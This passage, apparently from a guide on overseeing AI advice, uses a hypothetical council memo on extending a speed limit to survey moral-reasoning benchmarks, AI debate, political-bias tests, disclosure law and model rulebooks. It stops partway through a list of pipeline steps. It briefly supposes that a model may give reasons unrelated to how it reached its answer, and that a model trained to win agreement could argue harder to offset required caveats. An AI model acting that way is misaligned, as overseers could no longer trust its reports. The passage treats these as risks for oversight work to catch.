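| Explains why safety outweighs delay | +3 | No |
| Compares the extension with other uses of the money | +2 | No |
| Recommends something illegal | −3 | Yes, by avoiding it |

The memo earns 8 of the 15 available points, or 53 per cent. A memo that raised the same considerations but advised scrapping the limit would score the same, as *MoReBench* intends. *MoReBench* tested its rubrics by having experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference was not statistically significant. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a moderate bias, but the result suggests that the rubrics don't simply reward a favoured conclusion.

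The researchers then graded the reasoning of 14 models. On average, the models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations against each other.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that low scores on this benchmark reflect the rubrics more than the models. The experts were instructed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but Zhu and Lazar judged 44 per cent of the criteria too specific. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

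The rewriting is also open to objection because GPT-5.4 decided which criteria broke the rule and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its changes, although both were among the models under test. The new rubrics also barely separate strong models from weak ones. GPT-5.4 scored 89.9 and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0. Small models may really be that good at basic moral analysis, or the test may have become too easy to show the difference. Zhu and Lazar favour the first explanation, but they accept that rubrics of this sort can't establish whether a recommendation fits the reasoning before it. This gap is serious because a memo could list every relevant consideration and then recommend something that none of them supports.

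They also asked models to write rubrics instead of answers, and this result is easier to use. The rubrics from three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the human experts had included. Even a small Llama model, whose answers earned 54 per cent, wrote rubrics that covered 81 per cent. Models can evidently identify many considerations that they leave out of their answers.

A reviewer can therefore ask a model, before showing it the memo, to list what good advice about a speed limit should address, and then compare the memo with the list. People should also add to the list. In Zhu and Lazar's comparison, the points that only models raised were mostly about practical advice and how to frame the dilemma, while the experts contributed more of the unique points about effects on institutions and the public.

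### Swapping the parties and the wording

A rubric assesses one answer at a time, while a consistency test compares several. The tester changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the recommendation also changes.

In a well-known hiring experiment of this kind, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, to which they had randomly assigned white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The names alone affected how many employers replied. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that such a test requires only partial knowledge of the right answers. Nobody knows whether an employer should interview a particular applicant, but most people agree that the applicant's name shouldn't decide it.

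For the memo, the tester could change which political party proposed the extension, or ask whether the council should reject it rather than approve it. As when testing a sorter, the tester should also make some changes that do matter, such as raising the delay from one minute to ten.

Models often change their value judgments when a question is reworded. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, put 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions to four models and then paraphrased them. On 155 of the 300, at least one model changed its position. The rate for any single model would be lower, but a council can't rely on advice that depends on how a clerk phrased the request. Zhu and Lazar cite another study, in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity.

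A model can be right to change its answer when the tester changes the case. If the tester moves the trial from a rich district to a poor one, more children may play in the street there and fewer residents may drive. The tester has to decide in advance which differences are relevant, and that is partly a value judgment. As with forecasts, consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model might leave out the bus passengers in every district.

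### Debate before a judge

A reviewer working alone may not notice that the council chose its trial streets after a bad year. An opponent with a reason to attack the memo is more likely to point it out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on this principle. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and each system learns to win that decision. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a contest is harder than refuting a lie.

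The judge doesn't have to follow every possible argument. If one debater says the trial worked and the other attacks the choice of streets, the first must answer that point or lose. The debate narrows until it reaches something the judge can assess, such as the collision records for the year before the trial.

Irving and colleagues tested a very simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. The task has little to do with ethics, and the researchers acknowledged that someone could accept such results and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions. They also wondered whether arguments would move people away from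 moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with.

Most later experiments have also used questions with known answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed disputed factual claims. Every type of judge was more accurate after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the subject. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy made no significant difference. Each question had only two options, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

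Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, although that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit for people carried over to related questions that the debaters had not discussed. People's accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant.

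Researchers have also tested debate on value questions. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the models then debated each other before an AI judge on the 145 questions where all four had kept their positions. Because these questions had no right answers, the researchers could measure which model won but not whether debate led to better judgments.

In repeated debates on the same question, with different debaters on each side, the judge chose the same side about 85 per cent of the time. The experiment can't show whether the judge had made up its mind beforehand or one side had better arguments. Models also tended to abandon their earlier position when given information that the judge was likely to disagree with it. When speakers took turns, the second speaker had an advantage.

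*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that debate is meant for questions without an independent source of truth, so nobody can measure whether it produced the correct answer. Debate might also amplify a judge's prejudices, since debaters learn to say whatever wins. One proposed test is to have people judge résumés after a short debate and see whether the applicants' names affect their judgments less than they would without it. Until there are such results for value questions, an overseer can use debate to find weak premises and missing considerations, but should not assume the winning side is correct.

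### How NewsBench tests neutrality

A separate group of tests measures whether a model favours one political side. For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with journalists, policy specialists and intelligence professionals to set standards for answers about politics and current events. They concluded that judging whether an answer is neutral requires looking at the question, so their method first sorts prompts by type. The examples below are invented.

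| Type of prompt | Example | What a neutral answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "Write a speech in favour of the 20 mph limit" | Carries out the request faithfully |
| Loaded | "Why does the council hate drivers?" | Corrects the premise without overcorrecting |
| Normative | "Should the council extend the limit?" | Balances the competing views |

The scheme also has separate standards for factual and open-ended prompts, so the same one-sided speech can be a neutral response to one request and a biased response to another.

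Experts agreed more on whether answers were neutral (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72) than on whether evidence supported individual claims (0.39). AI judges also scored higher on neutrality, with a macro F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.69 on claims.

The experts' disagreements about claims were mostly over how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ over whether the evidence supported "most". For neutrality, they had a flowchart that probably settled many such questions for them. The comparison is good evidence that detailed rules help people reach the same verdict, but it doesn't show that values are easier to judge than facts.

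Agreement under a set of rules doesn't show that the rules are right. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. They describe the main principles, but the full flowcharts are proprietary, so outsiders can't see every value choice in them or apply them to their own prompts.

Neutrality is also different from soundness. A memo that gave three weak arguments for extending the limit and three equally weak ones against it might pass as balanced, while a careful case for the extension might fail because it took a side, even though the council had asked for a recommendation. Neutrality scores are not a good guide to accuracy either. GPT-5.5's answers were free of false claims 91.1 per cent of the time and neutral 74.8 per cent of the time, while the figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 58.9 and 82.2 per cent.

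### The laboratories' own tests of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests within about a month of each other. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) states that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction. The test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some of them emotionally charged, and checks each answer for five faults. MediaPost reports that three accounted for most of the bias: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and amplifying the user's anger or slant. The other two, refusing to answer and dismissing the user's view, were rare. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*, the GPT-5 models showed 30 per cent less bias than earlier ones, and OpenAI estimated that under 0.01 per cent of real ChatGPT responses showed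 any.

Anthropic's November test checks for consistency. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair makes a request from two opposing political positions, according to *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* from Stephen's Lighthouse. The grader compares the two answers for depth, tone and clarity, and checks for refusals and mentions of opposing views. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* gives even-handedness scores of 95 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94 for Claude Opus 4.1, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4.

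OpenAI's method can find a fault in a single answer, but the company has to define a good answer. Anthropic's method needs only to compare the answers each side gets, so it could give a high score to a model that serves both sides equally badly. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the method also covers only American politics and single exchanges.

Both companies were grading their own models, so the choice of grader matters. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 of its prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

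Wilde and colleagues criticise OpenAI for taking some of its criteria from models' own outputs, which they call circular. They also criticise both OpenAI and Anthropic for using prompts that were artificial or came from a narrow range of users. Their own results for newer models were less favourable. Claude Opus 4.7's non-neutral answers leaned left 12.7 times as often as right, and GPT-5.5's did so 15.5 times as often. Because the tests and the models both differed, these results can't show whether either company's models became more biased. A claim such as "95 per cent even-handed" means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

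### When reviewers bring their own values

Someone who wants slower streets may find the memo's reasoning better than it is. But reviewers can partly set aside their own opinions. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in AI models' answers on contentious issues. If people were only projecting their own politics, the two groups should have seen opposite slants. The similar scores for opposite conclusions in *MoReBench* also suggest that written criteria can limit the effect of a reviewer's preferences.

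Criteria still reflect the people who write them. About three-quarters of the *MoReBench* experts were men, and more than half were from the United States, so some of their agreement may come from assumptions that similar people share. Wilde and colleagues deliberately recruited experts with different perspectives, which helps. An overseer can also test reviewers by asking what they think of speed limits, then giving them equally careful arguments for and against the extension. If reviewers consistently give higher marks to the side they already favoured, their scores aren't measuring reasoning.

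### When a persuasive argument is a bad one

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing without making it easier to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge whether a model had solved maths problems correctly. The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the model's explanation. The study was too small to show that explanations did harm, but there was no sign that they helped.

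In a larger comparison with AI raters, the most accurate models' explanations tended to be among the least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference was mostly in the wrong answers. Training models on people's preferences may contribute, because it makes all explanations more fluent, including those for mistakes.

These were maths and factual questions. People reviewing value judgments have no answer key to correct them afterwards, so they could easily do worse. AI reviewers may not solve this problem. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some models rate debate speeches much as individual people do, but the ratings combine logic with persuasiveness, structure and tone. A model could therefore match human ratings and still overrate polished speeches, as people do.

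Zhu and colleagues found that changing the style of an explanation didn't help raters catch errors, but adding information from outside the explanation did. For maths, they compared the explanation with other attempts at the same problem. The equivalent for the memo is to give reviewers the results of the fact-checks and an independent draft that argues for the opposite recommendation.

Variety matters on a panel of reviewers, as it does on a panel of forecasters. In the 2026 debate study, Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss their verdicts in panels. When all the judges on a panel were alike, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In mixed panels, the pattern reversed.

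### When balance misleads

When a resident asks whether the police recorded 212 collisions, an answer would be misleading if it gave equal space to people who doubt the figure. Sorting prompts by type, as Wilde and colleagues do, avoids this for plain factual questions. But "Should the council keep a limit that doesn't work?" contains both a factual claim and a request for a value judgment. A pipeline that treats it as purely normative may balance two views about values without correcting the claim that the limit doesn't work.

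A balanced response can also avoid giving advice. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied only 32 per cent of the criteria for helpfulness in *MoReBench*, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-5. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it often discussed the considerations in a detached way and suggested a compromise without concrete steps. It would be hard to call such a response biased, but the council would still have to work out what to do.

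People also disagree about what counts as balance. Axios reports that a US executive order required AI companies doing business with the government to keep their chatbots free of political bias, but that its definition of bias leaned toward supporting the government's own position on contentious issues. An overseer who relies on a neutrality score should find out who wrote the standard and who applied it.

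### Can a value judgment be correct?

Whether Ruth or Owen could be right depends on what value judgments are, and philosophers disagree about that. Moral realists, such as Derek Parfit in *On What Matters* (2011), believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. On this view, if Ruth says the council ought to extend the limit and Owen denies it, one of them is mistaken. Further argument might show which, but agreement between two reviewers doesn't make them right.

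Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to some set of standards. Gilbert Harman defended a version of this view in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). A reviewer who accepts it should find out which standards apply in the town. If the council has adopted a transport plan that puts safety ahead of journey times, Ruth has the better case, though Owen might have the better case in a town with different standards.

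On a related view, the right judgment is the one people would reach with full knowledge, unlimited time and an awareness of their own biases. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* calls this "reflective equilibrium", philosophers' term for a state in which a person's principles and judgments fit together. According to the paper, some disagreements would probably survive even then. Reviewers can approximate these conditions by giving people better information and more time, but they should report any disagreements that remain.

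Expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn in *Ruling Passions* (1998), hold that a value judgment primarily expresses an attitude rather than describing something. On this view, Ruth is endorsing the extension and Owen is opposing it. Each can still criticise the other for relying on a false belief or holding attitudes that conflict, so most of the checks on the memo would work as before.

J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that moral claims are meant to describe objective values, but that no such values exist, so the claims are all false. A reviewer who took this view would gain nothing by marking the recommendation "false", because advice that the council ought to scrap the limit would get the same label. The reviewer could instead ask whether the extension would serve aims the council already has, which turns much of the question into a forecast.

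On any of these views, a reviewer can object to a recommendation that relies on a wrong figure or treats identical cases differently. The views differ mainly over what to do when two people have corrected all such faults and still disagree. A realist has reason to keep looking for the answer, while a relativist might consult the town's standards. An expressivist might treat the remaining disagreement as something to negotiate or put to a vote.

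An overseer doesn't have to choose a theory before starting a review. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* observes that even if some actions are objectively good, nobody can yet use that goodness as a target for training AI. Reviewers can't check answers against it either. A review of the memo should therefore never conclude "correct", but it can conclude "no fault found" and list the checks the reviewers made and the value premise the council would have to accept.

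## Disclosing what is a forecast or a judgment, and on what basis

Even if reviewers find no fault in the memo's recommendation, the council may still have to decide whether to accept a value premise behind it, and it can only do that if someone tells it what the premise is. Disclosure means telling readers what kind of claim they are reading, what it is based on and how uncertain it is.

### Two sentences from the memo, rewritten

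For a checkable fact, a source and a date are usually enough. A forecast needs a probability, the assumptions behind it and what would change it. A value judgment needs the values it relies on, the main opposing view and the name of whoever decided how the model weighs those values when the user hasn't told it how. That may be the developer, through training, or a company that built a product on the model, through instructions the user never sees.

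The memo's original forecast was "If the council extends the limit, collisions will be below 180 in 2027". With invented figures, a fuller version might read:

> **Forecast.** If the 20 mph limit covers every residential street by the end of 2026 and stays in force throughout 2027, there is an 80 per cent chance that the police will record fewer than 180 injury collisions in 2027. Without the extension, the chance is 35 per cent. The town recorded 212 in 2025, and its total has fallen this steeply in about 30 per cent of past two-year periods. The forecast assumes the new streets will respond as the trial streets did. If average speeds on the new streets have fallen by less than 2 mph by March 2027, the chance drops to 55 per cent.

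"The council should extend the limit" might become:

> **Recommendation.** The council should extend the limit. This relies on the judgment that preventing about 12 injury collisions a year is worth adding a minute to each of 15,000 daily car trips. That is about 7,600 hours of delay for each collision prevented. Opponents mainly argue that this is too much delay when most of the injuries are minor. In its request, the council did not say how to weigh injuries against delay, so the AI model used its own default, which is not council policy. The model did not compare other uses of the money.

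Both versions are easier to challenge. A councillor can see that the model gives an 80 per cent chance to something that has happened in 30 per cent of past periods, and can ask whether one trial justifies the difference. Someone who would not accept 7,600 hours of delay to prevent one collision can see exactly where they disagree with the memo.

They are also about ten times as long as the originals, so an overseer should ask for full disclosure only on the claims that a decision depends on, and accept a short label on the rest.

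The model can draft most of the disclosure, but it may give reasons that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. The pipeline should fill in whatever it can from its own records, such as the instructions the model received and the searches it ran. Those records can show that the model never looked up bus timetables, even if the memo suggests it considered bus passengers.

### What companies must tell investors

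US securities law has treated facts, forecasts and opinions differently for decades. Investors can sue a company that misstates last year's revenue, but the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 often protects a company whose forecast turns out to be wrong. Congress wanted companies to publish forecasts, which many were reluctant to do because shareholders tended to sue when the share price fell.

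The act's "safe harbor" covers forward-looking statements, which include projections, plans and the assumptions behind them. A company is protected if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and includes "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ. Even without these, it is protected unless the investors prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false or misleading. The safe harbor applies to private lawsuits, not government enforcement, and it excludes some documents, including those for a company's first sale of shares to the public.

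The word "or" between the two routes has caused much of the criticism. Several appeals courts have read it to mean that good enough cautionary language protects a company even if its executives knew the forecast was false. Critics say this lets companies lie as long as they attach a warning. In an earlier case under a similar, court-made rule, a federal judge compared giving such a warning to telling a hiking companion that there might be a ditch ahead when you know the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

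Companies have also packed their filings with standard warnings that fit any forecast. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), an appeals court found the company's warning about its risky bonds too vague, partly because the company hadn't changed the wording after receiving bad news. The investors still lost, because they hadn't shown that the executives knew the forecast was misleading. The court also suggested that Congress clarify how to judge whether a company has warned of the right risks.

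An overseer can use the court's reasoning as a test. They could give the model a version of the case in which the trial streets had an unusually bad year before the trial, then check whether the stated assumptions and risks change. A caveat that stays the same whatever the facts gives the reader no information about this forecast.

Courts also judge the factual part of a mixed claim separately from the forecast. In a 2017 case about Quality Systems, a medical software company, an appeals court held that a company cannot protect a false description of its current sales by combining it with a forecast of growth. The memo's forecast likewise shouldn't make anyone more lenient about the figure of 212.

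The main case on opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

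The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Investors would expect some legal inquiry behind such a statement in a formal filing. They would not expect the company to mention every contrary fact, since they know opinions often involve weighing conflicting evidence. Justice Scalia objected that investors could now attack an honest opinion by complaining that the company had disclosed too little of its basis.

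This idea from securities law is especially useful for reviewing AI advice. The standard that Evans and colleagues proposed would probably allow "in our view, the council should extend the limit". Under a rule like the one in *Omnicare*, the reviewer would ask what a reasonable councillor would assume about the work behind that sentence. Most would assume that the model had at least considered other uses of the money. If it hadn't, adding "in our view" would not make the advice any less misleading.

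Other parts of the law don't transfer well to AI models. The *Omnicare* rule depends partly on whether the speaker sincerely held the opinion, and nobody can cross-examine a model about that. Companies write careful warnings because they fear lawsuits, but a model doesn't face that risk and can attach many caveats to every sentence. Omnicare's opinion was also about whether its contracts were legal, which a court can decide. Whether safer streets justify slower journeys is a value judgment, and there the rule only helps a reader see how much work went into the answer.

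### How US intelligence analysts separate evidence from judgment

In 2002, a US intelligence assessment stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Analysts had inferred this from weak evidence but worded it like an observation. Congress responded to this and other failures with a 2004 law that called for reports to distinguish the underlying intelligence from analysts' assumptions and judgments. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) turned this requirement into working standards in 2007, and the government revised the directive in 2015.

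In the directive, "judgment" means a conclusion drawn from evidence, such as a forecast or a claim about the present, rather than a value judgment. The directive requires analysts to state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the evidence, and to explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change their conclusion. The rewritten forecast follows this pattern by stating an assumption about the new streets and including a speed check in March.

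ICD 203 also sets the words that analysts use for probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must keep likelihood separate from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgment is. They may not put both in the same sentence. A model could estimate an 80 per cent chance of success from 40 similar towns or from one trial. A council should expect the estimate based on one trial to change more as evidence arrives.

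The main criticism is that readers don't interpret the words as the table defines them. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested this with 924 people in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (2019). When people saw only the words, their interpretations matched the official ranges 32 per cent of the time on average. Printing the range in brackets after each term raised this to 66 per cent. Putting the range in a link or a pop-up note did not help much, so a glossary at the back of a report probably won't either.

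The terms are also imprecise. "Likely" covers both 56 and 79 per cent, and the memo's 80 per cent falls on the boundary with "very likely". In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded more than 888,000 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to categories like these. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals. A model can give a number as easily as a word, so there is little reason to use the terms without numbers in an AI pipeline.

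Intelligence agencies also have checks that an AI pipeline lacks. Managers review an analyst's draft, colleagues can challenge it, and officials can question the analyst in person months later. Because analysts are supposed to avoid advocating policy, ICD 203 gives no guidance on how to disclose the values behind a recommendation.

### The rules that AI companies set for their models

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, on October 29, 2026. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that a model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. One of the five values in the new version is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates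 Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An August update had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

OpenAI (2025) gave more specific instructions in the version dated October 27, 2025. It told the model to explain the context and main perspectives on most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a stance, but to say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. If a user pressed the model to choose a side, it was to add that its answer didn't necessarily reflect its developer's view. In one example of a good response, a user insists on an answer and the model flips an imaginary coin and says "yes", which discloses the basis of the answer, although a council would want a better basis.

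The 2025 version also treated opinions and forecasts differently. The model was to present opinions as inherently subjective instead of expressing uncertainty about them. The 2025 version listed predictions among the things the model should be uncertain about, and the model was to stress uncertainty more when a mistake could do serious harm. But it was to use everyday phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asked for them. Under those rules, the model would write "probably below 180" in a memo, which readers could take to mean almost any probability above 50 per cent.

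Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice, so the broad approach to opinions and uncertainty probably survived. The instruction about percentages is less certain to have survived, because OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style guidance in the same rewrite. An overseer who wants probabilities should ask for them in the model's instructions rather than rely on a default.

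The rules on who sets the default matter more for value judgments. OpenAI writes the Spec, developers who build products direct the model within its limits, and users direct it within the limits of both. In another example from the 2025 version, a developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the approved answer is "No", followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the developer's instruction. It gave developers wide latitude to do this, but set tighter limits in ChatGPT itself, where it did not want outside customisation to introduce bias.

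A council could be in the same position as that user if it buys a transport-planning tool built on someone else's model, because the supplier may have instructed the model to favour lower limits. The council should ask to see any instructions about contested questions before relying on the tool's recommendations.

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic says it replaced a list of separate principles with a longer account of its reasons because it wants the model to apply good judgment in unfamiliar situations, including cases of moral uncertainty and disagreement. It concedes that specific rules can be more predictable and easier to test. The constitution compares Claude's role to that of a judge or civil servant serving people who disagree deeply. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer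 opinions on the most divisive ones, but should state clear evidence plainly even when some people won't like it. Claude should also convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

In November 2026, Mowshowitz still contrasted the constitution's emphasis on character with the Spec's emphasis on rules. For an overseer, the practical difference is in testing. An overseer can easily check a transcript for a rule such as "add that the answer isn't necessarily the developer's view", but needs something more like the argument review described earlier to judge whether Claude handled a moral disagreement wisely. Anthropic notes that the constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

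An overseer can use both documents as lists of things to test, but not as evidence of what a model does. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, and Anthropic tells readers to keep the gap between intention and reality in mind.

### Executive Order 14319

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, sets rules for the AI models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing.

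The order's first principle is "truth-seeking". When a user asks for facts or analysis, the model must be truthful, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The principle doesn't mention forecasts, though the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty presumably covers most of them.

The second principle is "ideological neutrality". Developers must not intentionally build political or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible" to the user. The second exception makes this partly a disclosure rule, because a developer can apparently build in a political judgment if users can easily find out about it. Vought does not define "readily accessible", so it is unclear whether a paragraph in a long policy document would be enough.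 The word "intentionally" also excludes any slant that a model picks up from its training data by accident.

Every agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. For more sensitive uses, an agency can also request:

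- the hidden instructions that tell the model how to respond when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests
- any changes that an intermediary made to the original model
- any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules
- features that make the model cite sources or show where its output came from

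Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures. They should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where feasible. It expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office decides otherwise.

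Critics object that the government has not itself been neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an "ideological dogma" and names no example from the political right. Vought's guidance restates the principle without that example, but the order still contains it. Developers have a commercial reason to take note. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its efforts at political even-handedness while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". This is a reason to count governments among the parties who may influence a default, though it doesn't show that the order changed Claude's answers.

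Most of these disclosures also go to the agency that buys the model, so the official who later reads a memo may never see them. A requirement to show sources comes closest to disclosure for individual claims, but it is optional.

### Whether disclosure changes what readers do

Labels are the easiest form of disclosure to add, but readers often overlook them. *Story Labels Alone Don't Increase Trust* (2017), a study by the Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas at Austin, tested labels such as "news", "analysis" and "opinion" on online articles. Nearly half of the participants did not notice whether their article had a label, and the labels had no effect on trust. A box within the article that explained the label was easier to remember. The experiment measured trust in the article, but not whether readers who notice a label examine an opinion more critically.

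Readers may also believe a label but respond to the text as they would have without it. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some people that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. About 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved.

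In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues report two experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which people wrote about contested issues with an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The users' views moved towards the assistant's position, usually without their noticing. Telling them about the bias before or after they used the assistant did not reduce the shift. A general notice that "this model may be biased" is therefore unlikely to protect the council. Nobody seems to have tested a more specific disclosure, such as "the model was told to favour lower limits", in the same way.

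The results for uncertainty are more encouraging. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the system less often and answered correctly more often. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, so the wording of a caveat can apparently affect whether it works.

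*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people distrust sound information. It reports five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure lowered trust only slightly, while stating the uncertainty in words lowered it more. This is another reason to put the probability in the memo as a number.

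In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted a model's answers more when the explanations were longer, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The explanation added to the rewritten forecast could therefore persuade councillors partly by looking thorough. But people judged the answers more accurately when the researchers adjusted the wording to match the model's confidence.

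Disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars more closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers were paid more when the estimates were too high, and some of these had to disclose that incentive. Those who disclosed it suggested about $24 on average, compared with about $20 for those who didn't, perhaps because they felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate or that they needed to compensate for the expected scepticism. Estimators who were told of the incentive discounted the advice, but not enough, and they earned less than those who weren't told.

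*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports later experiments in which people sometimes trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. A councillor probably feels little need to spare a chatbot's feelings, so this effect may be weaker with AI. The exaggeration could still occur if a developer trains a model to win users' agreement, since the model could learn to argue harder to offset a required caveat. Having the pipeline add the disclosure after the model has written the memo would leave less opportunity for this.

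Most of these experiments measured trust, agreement or attitudes, but an overseer needs to know whether a disclosure helps readers tell good advice from bad. One way to test this is to write a sound memo and a faulty one, and show each to different readers with and without the disclosure. Suppose that 70 per cent of readers accept either memo without it. If acceptance falls to 55 per cent for both, the disclosure has only made readers more suspicious. If acceptance stays near 70 per cent for the sound memo and falls to 40 per cent for the faulty one, readers are using the disclosure to distinguish between them.

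## Running the checks together and preventing evasion

The council needs one report on the memo, not separate results from a fact-checker, a forecast log and a panel of reviewers. A pipeline can produce that report in five steps:

1. Split the answer into parts, and record which parts depend on which.
2. Sort each part by kind, and record how sure the sorter is.
3. Send each part to the check for its kind.
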